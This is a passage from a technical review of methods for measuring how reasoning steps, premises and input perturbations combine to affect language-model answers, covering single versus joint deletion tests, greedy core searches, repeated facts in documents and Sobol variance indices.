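Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each reasoning step both with the preceding steps intact and with small random changes to the numbers in all of those steps. In both cases, they compare the original step with a version whose numbers they have changed in the same way. For each version, they stop the reasoning right after the step, add "The final result is" and record the probability that the model gives the answer it reached after its full reasoning.

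This is a 2×2 design, with the step as one unit and everything before it as the other. It produces two effects and a score:

- necessity effect = v(step and context) − v(context only)
- sufficiency effect = v(step only) − v(neither)
- True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

The interaction between a step and its context is the step's necessity effect minus its sufficiency effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure all four outputs needed to calculate the interaction, but their score averages the absolute values of the two effects, so the difference cannot be recovered from the score. In the constructed table below, four steps have the same score although they combine with their contexts in different ways.

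| | Redundancy | Conjunction | Additive effects | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step and context intact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Context only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Necessity effect | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency effect | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| True-Thinking Score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

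The score still detects redundancy that a leave-one-out test would miss. A step that checks the model's result repeats what earlier steps established, so changing it usually has no effect while those steps are intact. If the earlier numbers are altered, a model that uses the check can recover the right answer, while one that ignores it will follow the errors. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both. They also found that the effect of changing a step often differed depending on whether the earlier steps were intact or altered, which is direct evidence of interactions. They argue that both effects are needed to find the steps that matter.

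A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. At that threshold, neither effect can exceed 0.01 in size, nor can the interaction, which rules out a sizeable redundancy between the step and the preceding context as a whole. By this measure, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures come from a revised version of the 2025 paper that covers newer models.

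A step with a low score can still affect the answer through other joint dependencies. The two effects correspond to a leave-one-out test and an add-one test on the text up to that point, and both tests miss the dependence when the answer requires any two of three steps to be intact. The last of the three steps would score 0, although it decides the answer whenever exactly one of the other two is intact.

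Stopping the model right after a step can also hide the step's effect, because a step may be useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose the third step of a long solution defines a variable that the model first uses in the twentieth. If the model stops at the third step, it may have almost no chance of giving the right answer whether or not the definition is correct, so both effects would be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps score higher on average. This problem would produce that pattern, but later steps may also matter more. They describe their method as approximate and say that it may miss some causal pathways.

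They also tested the steps jointly. For Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest. It kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly. This supports the claim that many low-scoring steps are dispensable even as a group, at least while the high-scoring ones remain.

### Searching for a sufficient set of steps

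Another approach is to look for a small set of steps that supports the answer without the others. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, call the smallest such set a minimal core. Finding it with certainty could mean trying every combination, or 1,024 for a ten-step response. They instead use greedy backward elimination:

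1. Start with the full reasoning and try deleting each step in turn.
2. Among the deletions that keep the answer, make the one that appears to do the least harm.
3. Repeat the tests on the shortened text, and stop when every further deletion would change the answer.

With ten steps, a search that tests every remaining step before each deletion takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks. After the first deletion, each check removes a step from a text that already lacks at least one other, so the search can find redundancies that a leave-one-out test misses.

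The search may not find the smallest core. Suppose step 1 alone is enough for the answer, and steps 2 and 3 are enough together. If the search deletes step 1 first, it must keep steps 2 and 3, so it ends with a core of two steps instead of one. This core is only locally minimal, which means that deleting any one of its steps would leave too little to reach the answer.

In a study published in May 2026, Chowdhury and Manocha ran this search on GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, using six sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. On average they removed 46% of the steps, and the shortened reasoning led to the original answer in 86% of cases. On GSM8K, the search cut GPT-5's reasoning from 9.8 steps to 3.8 and preserved 96% of its answers. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it removed fewer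 of the steps (34%) but also preserved fewer of the answers (77%).

The procedure accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so the final answer should match every time, not 86% of the time. Chowdhury and Manocha do not explain the difference. The model's answers may have varied from run to run, so that a core passed during the search but failed when they tested it again. Whatever the cause, 46% is not the share of steps they could remove without changing any answers.

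One of their examples shows why steps outside a core may still have been used. The problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². The response uses an algebraic identity to reach 58, then finds that the two numbers are 3 and 7 and calculates 3² + 7² = 58. The search kept three of the six steps, and they treat the second calculation as redundant checking. But either calculation gives the answer, so a search in a different order could have kept the second and discarded the first. Deleting any one step would probably not change the answer, because the response reaches it twice.

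Chowdhury and Manocha recognise this weakness in leave-one-out scores. Their finding that the top three steps hold 65% of the measured necessity is also based on these scores, so it describes the support unique to each step.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (April 2026) applies a stricter search to mathematical reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. It uses only problems that the model solved with reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it, which provides the baseline that the sufficiency score lacks. Before the search, the researchers removed much of the obvious redundancy by deleting any step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, then cutting each text off at the earliest point where the model could answer correctly.

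The researchers then looked for a core subsequence, a short selection of steps in their original order that met two conditions. The model had to answer correctly in at least four of five attempts, and it had to assign the selection a reasonably high probability as a continuation of the problem. The second condition excludes texts that contain little more than the answer. The researchers chose which steps to try deleting first by using gradients, which estimate how strongly each step affects the probability of later ones.

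Even after the initial cuts, the core contained only 18% to 31% of the remaining steps, depending on the model and the problem set. Deleting steps in random order gave cores of 22% to 33%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reasoning and ranked the steps by importance, the cores were larger, at 31% to 43%, so its ranking was a worse guide to which steps the search could delete than random order was.

Changing single steps had no measurable effect, which led the researchers to work with groups of steps. Redundancy would explain this result, but so would most steps being irrelevant. The core search partly distinguishes the two explanations, because it continues until some of the remaining steps are indispensable. It still provides little evidence about whether the discarded steps were redundant or irrelevant.

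### Individually deletable and jointly removable steps

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test on the reasoning steps in correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. Only 205 of 11,549 deletions changed the answer. The rate ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 8.9% for Qwen3, both on GSM8K.

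These results are hard to reconcile with the 91% necessity that Basu and Chakraborty found for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter version had a rate of 4.4% in the test by Zhai and colleagues. The models differ in size, and the two teams divided the reasoning and asked for the answers differently, but such a large gap suggests that the details of the procedure can matter as much as the model.

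Zhai and colleagues also tested groups of steps by cutting solutions off early and making the model answer. For QwQ-32B, the opening step was enough in more than half of the correct solutions. In a separate test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a judge model could always find QwQ's correct answer in just the last 5% of the text. If the beginning and the end are each enough, deleting any single step cannot change the answer. But the end of a solution often simply states the result. The shortest beginning they tested also already contained one step, so QwQ may not have needed any steps to answer.

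The 44-point difference between the 90% and the 46% that Chowdhury and Manocha removed is not the share of steps that are redundant, even for a single response, as three constructed ten-step examples show.

| Response | Individually deletable | Jointly removable | Difference | Steps involved in redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needed step and nine fillers | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0% |
| Two independent routes of five steps | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 100% |
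| Ten steps, each sufficient alone | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 100% |

The first percentage is the share of steps that can each be deleted alone, and the second is the share in one group that can be deleted together. If both come from the same response and extra steps never spoil the answer, their difference is the share of steps that are in the core but individually deletable. Any positive difference then proves that some steps matter jointly. It does not measure how many, because it leaves out the spare copies outside the core.

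The published figures come from different sets of responses. Zhai and colleagues used only correct solutions and pooled their steps, so longer solutions count for more. Chowdhury and Manocha averaged over models and question sets, included wrong answers and lost 14% of the original answers. Both tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, where 99.5% of steps could be deleted individually in one study and 41% could be removed together in the other. But the average solution had 32 steps in the first study and 12 in the second, so a step is not the same unit in both, even with the same model and question set.

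Chowdhury and Manocha make a fairer comparison by deleting steps in two orders on the same question sets. One order ranked steps by their leave-one-out scores on the full text, lowest first. The other came from the greedy search, which retests the remaining steps after every deletion. If the steps had additive effects, retesting would not change the order.

| Target share of steps removed | Random order | Leave-one-out order | Greedy search |
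|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% of answers kept | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Leave-one-out scores thus identify dispensable steps much better than chance, but the greedy search preserved the answer 7 to 9 percentage points more often. Interactions probably explain part of this advantage. The scoring may explain another part, because when the greedy search ran out of safe deletions before reaching the target, Chowdhury and Manocha scored the longer text that remained.

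## Experiments comparing single and joint perturbations

A study has to run single and joint tests on the same items to find out how often single changes mislead. Studies that have done this changed different things, including facts in a document, the quality of an image and instructions in a prompt, so their rates do not all measure the same thing.

### Facts that appear in several places

A company report may show a figure in a chart and repeat it in the text and summary. Hiding only the chart then leaves the model's answer unchanged, because the figure still appears elsewhere. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often documents repeat facts and compared hiding one copy with hiding all of them.

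They annotated 420 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG, two collections of questions about long documents. For each answer, they listed the separate facts it requires, then looked for every place in the document that is enough by itself to establish each fact. The datasets already mark one or more of these places as the correct source, called the gold location, and any other place is a copy. A strict copy must give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" is not a strict copy of 33%.

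Claude, a language model, annotated the questions. Two human reviewers then re-annotated 60 of them without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the gold location. The true share is probably higher, because both reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions from this collection that Claude had labelled as having none. Correcting for such misses raises the estimate to between 30% and 33%, but the correction is based on only those 15 questions.

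For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave each model six pages that included the gold location and, for 56 of the 154 items, a copy on another page. They hid text behind grey boxes that covered the gold location, every known location of the fact, or random lines of the same total area. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol read images of the pages. Qwen3-4B read the text, with a marker replacing each hidden line. The table covers only the items with a copy that each model answered correctly when nothing was hidden.

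| Model | Items | Still correct with gold hidden | Still correct with all locations hidden | Dependence missed by the single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 | 9 | 16 (55%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 | 8 | 12 (46%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 | 17 | 13 (41%) |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 19 | 5 | 14 (56%) |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, hiding the gold location changed nothing, but hiding every location made the answer wrong. The counts are small, so the estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL of 37% to 75%.

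A further run completes the four results needed to calculate an interaction for Qwen3-4B. Hiding only the copies left 76% of its answers correct, the same as hiding only the gold location, and hiding both left 20%. From the 100% baseline, the two separate drops add up to 48 percentage points, while the joint drop is 80, so the interaction is 100 − 76 − 76 + 20 = −32 points.

Hiding random lines changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the grey boxes alone do not explain the result. The other 98 items were controls whose key number or phrase appeared only at the gold location, so hiding that location should have made them unanswerable. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance to count the method as valid for a model if no more than 20% of these answers survived, excluding controls the model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14%) and Qwen3-4B (12%) met this threshold, but InternVL3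 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 (28%) did not.

In most of the surviving controls for those two models, the fact was still somewhere in the input, for example in a picture that the boxes did not cover. Such a leak lets an answer survive both the single and joint tests, which would make the missed share look smaller. The failed check is therefore not a strong reason to doubt the effect.

The 41% to 56% range applies only when the input repeats the fact. If a fifth to a third of questions include such a repeat, and a single-perturbation test misses about half of those, the test would misjudge very roughly 10% to 16% of correct answers overall.

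Yuan and colleagues separate three properties that testers often confuse:

- Region necessity is whether the answer changes when one location is hidden. The single test measures this correctly.
- Fact dependence is whether the answer changes when every location of the fact is hidden. This requires the joint test.
- Source attribution is which location the model actually read. As with the police notice and the radio bulletin, neither test can establish this.

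Confusing the first two causes practical problems. One published method, EVICT, hides the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if hiding the region does not change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold location, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers when a copy was present, compared with 16% for the controls. The DocAttriBench benchmark uses single-region hiding to choose its correct sources and filters out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions without a copy but only 37% of those with one, so it underrepresents the questions most likely to expose the weakness of single tests.

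A joint test of this kind requires finding the copies first. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. They had Qwen2.5-VL write down the fact shown at the gold location, collected passages with the same key phrases or similar wording, and asked the model whether each passage established the fact by itself. Hiding the passages it accepted cut the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three models in this comparison. Hiding every annotated copy, in blocks of the same kind, cut it to 20–24%, so the automatic search achieved about 78% of that reduction.

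Hiding every block that contained a key phrase, without checking the block first, did even better by that measure, leaving only 8% to 21% of answers correct. But this rule hid three times as much area, and it changed whether the answer was correct in 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% when only the checked passages were hidden. A tester who hides too much can't tell whether the answer depended on the fact or on something else hidden with it.

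### Whether a model combines two facts

Conjunctions raise the opposite worry, that a model may correctly answer a question designed to need two facts by using only one. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, give the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. If no other passage mentions a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without reading the Cold War passage.

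Their test removes the first fact and records the model's answer and confidence, then restores that fact and does the same for the second. It scores the more confident of the two answers. If that answer is correct, the model did not need both facts in the same input, so it could have used what they call disconnected reasoning.

With two facts, these runs are ordinary leave-one-out runs. With more, the test splits the facts into two groups in every possible way and removes each group in turn. There are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to split k facts, so three facts have three splits, each requiring one run with a single fact missing and one with two missing. The test classifies the model's reasoning as disconnected if any split gives the right answer.

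Trivedi and colleagues applied this to XLNet, a language model from 2019, on HotpotQA. It scored 71.9 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match the reference. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler, older network gained roughly the same number of points from combining facts, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from shortcuts. As a check, the researchers built a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test of disconnected reasoning as on the original questions.

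If a model has already memorized when the Cold War began, deleting that fact from the input does not remove it from the model. The text and the model's memory are then redundant, so the test will count the answer as disconnected even if the model properly connected the two dates. This weakness matters more for current models. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge it and propose a stricter task in which the model must predict whether the text contains enough information, and gets credit only if it classifies both the full and reduced texts correctly. When they trained XLNet to exploit shortcuts, its score from disconnected reasoning was 59.8 on the original task but 40.7 on the stricter one.

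*FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea to test models that judge whether a document supports a claim. A document may contain several sets of sentences that are each enough to support the claim, so the test removes one sentence from every set. A sound model should accept the claim when given the full document and reject it when given the reduced one.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (January 2026) varies where the facts appear instead of deleting them. Across five language models and inputs of 18 documents, accuracy fell to the level of the fact in the position the model was most likely to overlook, as expected if the model needs every fact to answer. Models that reason at length before answering did as well with long, noisy inputs as with only the relevant documents, so the 2020 result for XLNet is a poor guide to what such models can do.

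*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) reported tests that withdraw premises after the model has answered. In one condition, a second derivation still supports the original answer. In the other, the tester withdraws that derivation too. One logic problem was whether a bald eagle was blue. After the first withdrawal, a rule and a fact still implied that it was, but all five models, from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, changed their answer to "Unknown" or "False". When the tester also withdrew the rule, the two Gemma models answered "Unknown", which was now correct.

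The problem was selected because it produced the most errors, so it does not indicate how common they are. But it shows that leave-one-out results can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may abandon its answer when it loses a premise that the conclusion did not need. The second condition alone would not expose this, since a model that abandons its answer after any withdrawal would pass.

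### Changes to images and questions

Failures that appear only when two changes are combined can be rare across test runs and still affect many questions. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested this in November on 1,500 questions about images. They damaged the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as swapping letters for their keyboard neighbours. Each change came in four strengths, giving 20 image changes, 20 question changes and 400 combinations for every question.

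They ran all of these on BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, then selected the questions that a model answered correctly without any changes and under each of the 40 single changes. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained character errors, but answered "Brown" when both changes were present.

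| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed every single test | 540 | 658 |
| Joint runs on those questions | 216,000 | 263,200 |
| Joint runs that failed | 1,111 (0.51%) | 1,098 (0.42%) |
| Questions with at least one failure | 155 (29%) | 170 (26%) |

Both percentages are correct because one is the share of joint runs that failed and the other is the share of questions with at least one failure. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures were spread over 155 questions, an average of about seven each. A question that fails 7 of its 400 joint runs has a failure rate of under 2% but still counts as affected. The same number of failures could have fallen on as few as three questions or on all 540. If every run had failed independently with a probability of 0.51%, about 87% of questions would have had at least one failure, so the failures are more clustered than independent failures would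 be.

The joint test also had more opportunities to find a failure, because each question that passed all 40 single changes was then tested with 400 combinations. Of the questions that passed every single-change test, 21% failed at least one combination for LLaVA and 61% did for BLIP-2, although only 145 questions had passed every single-change test for BLIP-2.

Noise cannot explain most of this. Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of passing runs. About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% of the passing runs failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. For 148 of the affected questions with Qwen2.5-VL and 157 with Qwen3-VL, at least one joint failure recurred while the unchanged input and both single changes still gave correct answers. Counting only these questions would lower the share of affected questions to 27% and 24%, respectively.

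The passing runs that were repeated failed about as often as the full set of joint runs had originally. The reported 26% and 29% come from a single pass through the 400 combinations, and a second pass might therefore produce many new failures, some in questions that had seemed safe. It is hard to say how many, because the repeated runs all came from questions that had failed in other runs, and those questions may be more fragile than average.

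If a model passes when each of two changes is made alone but fails when both are made together, the changes interact on a yes-or-no scale. On a graded scale, they may also interact, or their effects may add up, with neither large enough to change the answer alone.

In October, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) distinguished these cases in *VLTest*. They too ran the original input, each change alone and both together, but used their own methods to alter the images and reword the questions. For several models trained for specific image tasks, they also used log-probabilities or similar scores to measure how strongly each model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. Adding the two separate effects predicted the wrong answer in 83.5% of 84,768 joint failures. In the other 16.5%, the sum still favoured the correct answer, so only an interaction could explain the failure.

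This suggests that a tester who has graded scores could predict many joint failures from single tests. But the analysis included only cases that failed, so it does not show how many false alarms the same calculation would raise. Some are likely, because the joint effect in these failures was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Duan and colleagues also used a judge model to check whether each change had altered the correct answer. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, the two changes together had altered the correct answer, although neither did so alone. Counting every change in the model's answer as a failure would have wrongly included these cases.

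### Choosing which combinations to run

Few auditors can afford 400 runs per question. Wan and Wang used their complete results to calculate how many affected questions a tester would have found with only 25 joint runs on each one. They compared several ways of choosing the runs:

- Random choice takes any 25 combinations.
- A pairwise covering array is a set of runs in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, such as blur with keyboard errors, or blur with the highest question strength.
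- Maximum-first starts with the strongest image change and the strongest question change, then works down.
- A learned risk order starts with the combinations that caused the most failures in the other three models, on different images.

| Model | Random | Covering array | Maximum-first | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
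| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The learned order beat maximum-first by 15 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 for Qwen3-VL. Its five-point advantage for BLIP-2 could be due to chance. The advantage was largest with the fewest runs. With ten runs, the learned order found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for maximum-first.

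Covering arrays did worse because they guarantee coverage only of pairs of settings, whereas a failure may require a particular combination of four: the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the question change. An array can include blur with keyboard errors and still miss the strengths at which they cause a failure. It also uses some of its runs on weak changes, which rarely cause failures.

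Testing the strongest changes first is not enough to show that a question is safe either. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed at some other combination. Wan and Wang generated each strength of typing error separately, so the errors could fall on different letters and the strongest version does not contain all the weaker ones.

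The learned order takes few queries only if the earlier results already exist. Collecting those results from three other models would take about 330,000 to 420,000 queries, and testing 300 questions on a new model would then take about 10,000 to 13,000. The learned order therefore suits a company that tests successive versions of a model better than an auditor who examines one model once.

These experiments tested surface changes, not the removal of premises. Two annotators checked 300 of the edited questions and found that all kept their original meaning, so a correct answer should never have changed. Deleting a premise often should change the answer, and the tester wants to know which premises have that effect. The results show how single tests can miss failures, but the 26% and 29% are not estimates of how often a model's reasoning depends on premises jointly. There is also no reason to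 expect the same combinations to be risky when premises are deleted.

### Instructions in a prompt

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied the output format (no special format, JSON or XML), persona (none, generic developer or expert) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme emergency) in prompts for code. They tested all 27 combinations on 164 Python problems with five OpenAI models.

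For each of the eight combinations with all three constraints present, they calculated

residual = actual score − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

where each effect is the change from the baseline when that constraint is the only one. The residual averaged −7.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. They left out the reasoning model o3-mini because its score without any constraints was unusually low, at 60%, and rose by more than 20 points with a single constraint.

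The largest residual, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a large degradation, but the model solved 73.2% of the problems with that prompt and 73.8% with no constraints, a difference of one problem. JSON and urgency had each improved the score when used alone, so the additive prediction was 85.4%. The residual is large because those gains did not add up in combination. Six of the eight combinations beat the unconstrained prompt, and one of them produced the model's highest score, 84.8%.

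The paper calls the residual a three-way interaction, but it also contains the interactions between pairs:

residual = format–persona + format–urgency + persona–urgency + three-way interaction

The published averages are enough to separate the pairwise and three-way interactions for GPT-4o-mini. With no persona, prompts that combined a format with urgency averaged 79%, compared with the 89% predicted from their separate effects, so that pair contributes about −10 points. The other two pairs contribute about +1 each, which leaves an average of almost exactly zero for the three-way interaction. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about −5.5 points for the three pairs together and +1 for the three-way interaction.

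Averages can hide three-way interactions that are positive in some combinations and negative in others, and each problem received only one response per prompt. The significance tests do not resolve this uncertainty, because they compare the scores of two prompts and do not test whether the effects are additive. In these results, though, the shortfall came mainly from pairs of constraints. For GPT-4o-mini, testing format and urgency together would have been enough to detect it, without any persona in the prompt.

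## Variance-based analysis of premises and their combinations

A leave-one-out test always measures a unit's effect with every other unit intact. Variance-based analysis removes units at random, often many at once, and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each unit and each combination of units. Analysts call these shares of the variance Sobol indices. Razavi and colleagues trace the idea of variance-based analysis to 1905 and credit Ilya Sobol with the full framework, which he published in 1993.

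### Dividing the variance

The tester chooses a keep probability p and draws masks at random, so that each unit stays in the input with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 1/2, this amounts to tossing a coin for every premise. Over all such masks the output has an average, v₀, and a variance, V. The Sobol decomposition writes each output as the average plus a term for every unit, every pair and every larger group:

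v(S) = v₀ + Σ v_i + Σ v_ij + … + v_12…n

To find v_i, the tester fixes unit i as kept or removed, averages the output over all the masks that match, and subtracts v₀. To find v_ij, the tester fixes both i and j, averages, and subtracts v₀, v_i and v_j. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Because the tester switches the units independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to V. Dividing by V turns them into shares:

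- first-order index of i = variance of v_i / V
- interaction index of i and j = variance of v_ij / V
- total-effect index of i = sum of the shares of all terms that include i

The total-effect index is also the share of the variance that remains, on average, after the tester has fixed every unit except i.

In the constructed bridge problem with the queue report, all masks are equally likely at p = 1/2. The log-odds of "closed" then have a mean of −1 and a variance of 4.5. The mean is 0.5 with the wind reading and −2.5 without it, so the wind term is ±1.5 and its variance is 2.25, half of the total. The same calculation gives a variance of 1 for the rule and 0.25 for the queue report. The remaining variance of 1 comes from the interaction between the rule and the wind reading.

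| Premise | First-order index | Share from interactions | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 22% | 22% | 44% |
| Wind | 50% | 22% | 72% |
| Queue | 6% | 0% | 6% |

The total-effect indices add up to 122% because the indices for the rule and the wind reading each include the full interaction between them. If every premise contributed separately, the indices would add up to 100%.

### Shares for the basic patterns

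The same method works for the constructed patterns in which the output is 1 for "closed" and 0 for "open". In a conjunction of two premises, the output is 1 under one mask in four, so its average is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16. Keeping premise A raises the average to 1/2, and removing it lowers the average to 0. The term for A is therefore +1/4 or −1/4, with a variance of 1/16, or a third of the total. Premise B and the interaction each account for another third.

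| Pattern, with p = 1/2 | Each unit alone | Each pair | All three | Total for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of two | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| Redundancy of two | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| Exclusive-or of two | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Majority of three | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Leave-one-out testing gave the police notice and the radio bulletin scores of 0, but each has a total-effect index of 2/3. The three wind gauges, which both single-unit tests missed, each have a total-effect index of 1/2. In the exclusive-or case, knowing whether one report is present doesn't help predict the answer unless the other is known too, so all the variance comes from the interaction between the two reports.

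The pairwise interactions in the majority rule are zero only on average. The interaction between two gauges changes sign depending on the third reading, and at p = 1/2 the positive and negative values cancel out. This variation is counted in the three-way share.

Conjunction and redundancy have identical shares of variance because squaring removes the sign of each effect. The average output differs here, at 1/4 for the conjunction and 3/4 for the redundancy, but it does not reliably distinguish them when the input contains several patterns at once.

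Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, restore a sign to the total-effect index by multiplying it by the sign of the leave-one-out score. This reintroduces the original problem for two fully redundant premises, because their leave-one-out scores are 0, which makes their signed indices 0 too. If the scores are only close to 0, noise may determine the sign.

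### Estimating the indices from random masks

With a few premises, the tester can run every mask and calculate the shares exactly. Longer inputs require a sample, and the standard procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each containing N random masks. Each row is a mask and each column is a unit.
2. For each unit i, copy table A but take column i from table B. Call the result C_i.
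3. Run the model on every row of every table. This takes N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the n copies, or N(n + 2) in total.
4. Estimate V from the outputs for table A, then compare the outputs row by row.

Michiel Jansen published widely used formulas for the last step in 1999. If j is the row number, then

total-effect index of i ≈ Σ [v(A_j) − v(C_ij)]² / (2NV)

first-order index of i ≈ 1 − Σ [v(B_j) − v(C_ij)]² / (2NV)

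Tables A and C_i differ only in unit i, so any difference between their outputs comes from that unit, either alone or in combination with the others. Tables B and C_i agree only in unit i. The more that unit determines the output by itself, the closer those two outputs will be.

Suppose one row of A keeps the rule and the wind reading, while the same row of B keeps the wind reading and the queue report. The bridge table gives outputs of 2 and −1. For the rule, the row of C keeps only the wind reading, because B had removed the rule, and its output is −2. The squared difference is 16 from A's output and 1 from B's. Averaged over many rows, the squared difference from A approaches 4. Half of that, divided by 4.5, gives the rule's total-effect index of 44%.

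With p = 1/2, corresponding columns of A and B agree in half their entries on average, so about half the rows of C_i repeat a mask from A. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the tester can reuse the earlier results for those rows. Otherwise, the tester can run them again to measure the noise.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total-effect index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate for ranking the inputs and for estimating the indices. The inputs varied continuously, so the result is weaker evidence about premises that are either present or absent.

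The right value of N depends on the purpose. Fel and colleagues divided images into 49 regions and ranked them by their influence on an image classifier. The ranking after about 1,000 runs had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000, and after 7,000 runs the correlation was 0.97. To provide a comparison for its own method of analysing simulations, *SSRCA* (2025) uses N = 512 with ten inputs, which takes 6,144 runs. Ten premises have only 1,024 masks, so a tester could run every mask six times with the same number of runs. Sampling saves runs only when there are more premises. With 20 premises, the same N requires 11,264 runs, while running every mask once would take more than a million.

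### Noise in the model's output

If a model's answers vary from run to run, the total-effect formula treats that variation as an effect of whichever unit the tester has switched, so even a premise that the model ignores gets a positive score. If noise share means the part of the measured variance that comes from randomness, then

measured first-order index = (1 − noise share) × true index

measured total-effect index = (1 − noise share) × true index + noise share

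Noise therefore lowers the first-order index and usually raises the total-effect index, which widens the gap between them and can look like an interaction. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, derive equivalent formulas by treating the random seed as an extra input. They describe both indices as overestimated in their introduction, but under their formula noise lowers the first-order index.

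In a constructed example of the redundancy, the model answers "closed" 90% of the time if it has the police notice, the radio bulletin or both, and 10% of the time if it has neither. It ignores a third premise. The tester samples yes-or-no answers with p = 1/2.

| Index | True value | One answer per mask | Average of ten answers per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police notice, first-order | 33% | 19% | 31% |
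| Police notice, total-effect | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Ignored premise, first-order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignored premise, total-effect | 0% | 43% | 7% |

With one answer per mask, the ignored premise appears to take part in interactions that account for 43% of the variance. Testing more masks would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Averaging m answers for each mask divides the noise variance by m, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off*, give the bias that remains in the first-order index for any fixed m. Because each repeat uses a run that could have tested a new mask, they also propose a way to divide the available runs between repeats and new masks.

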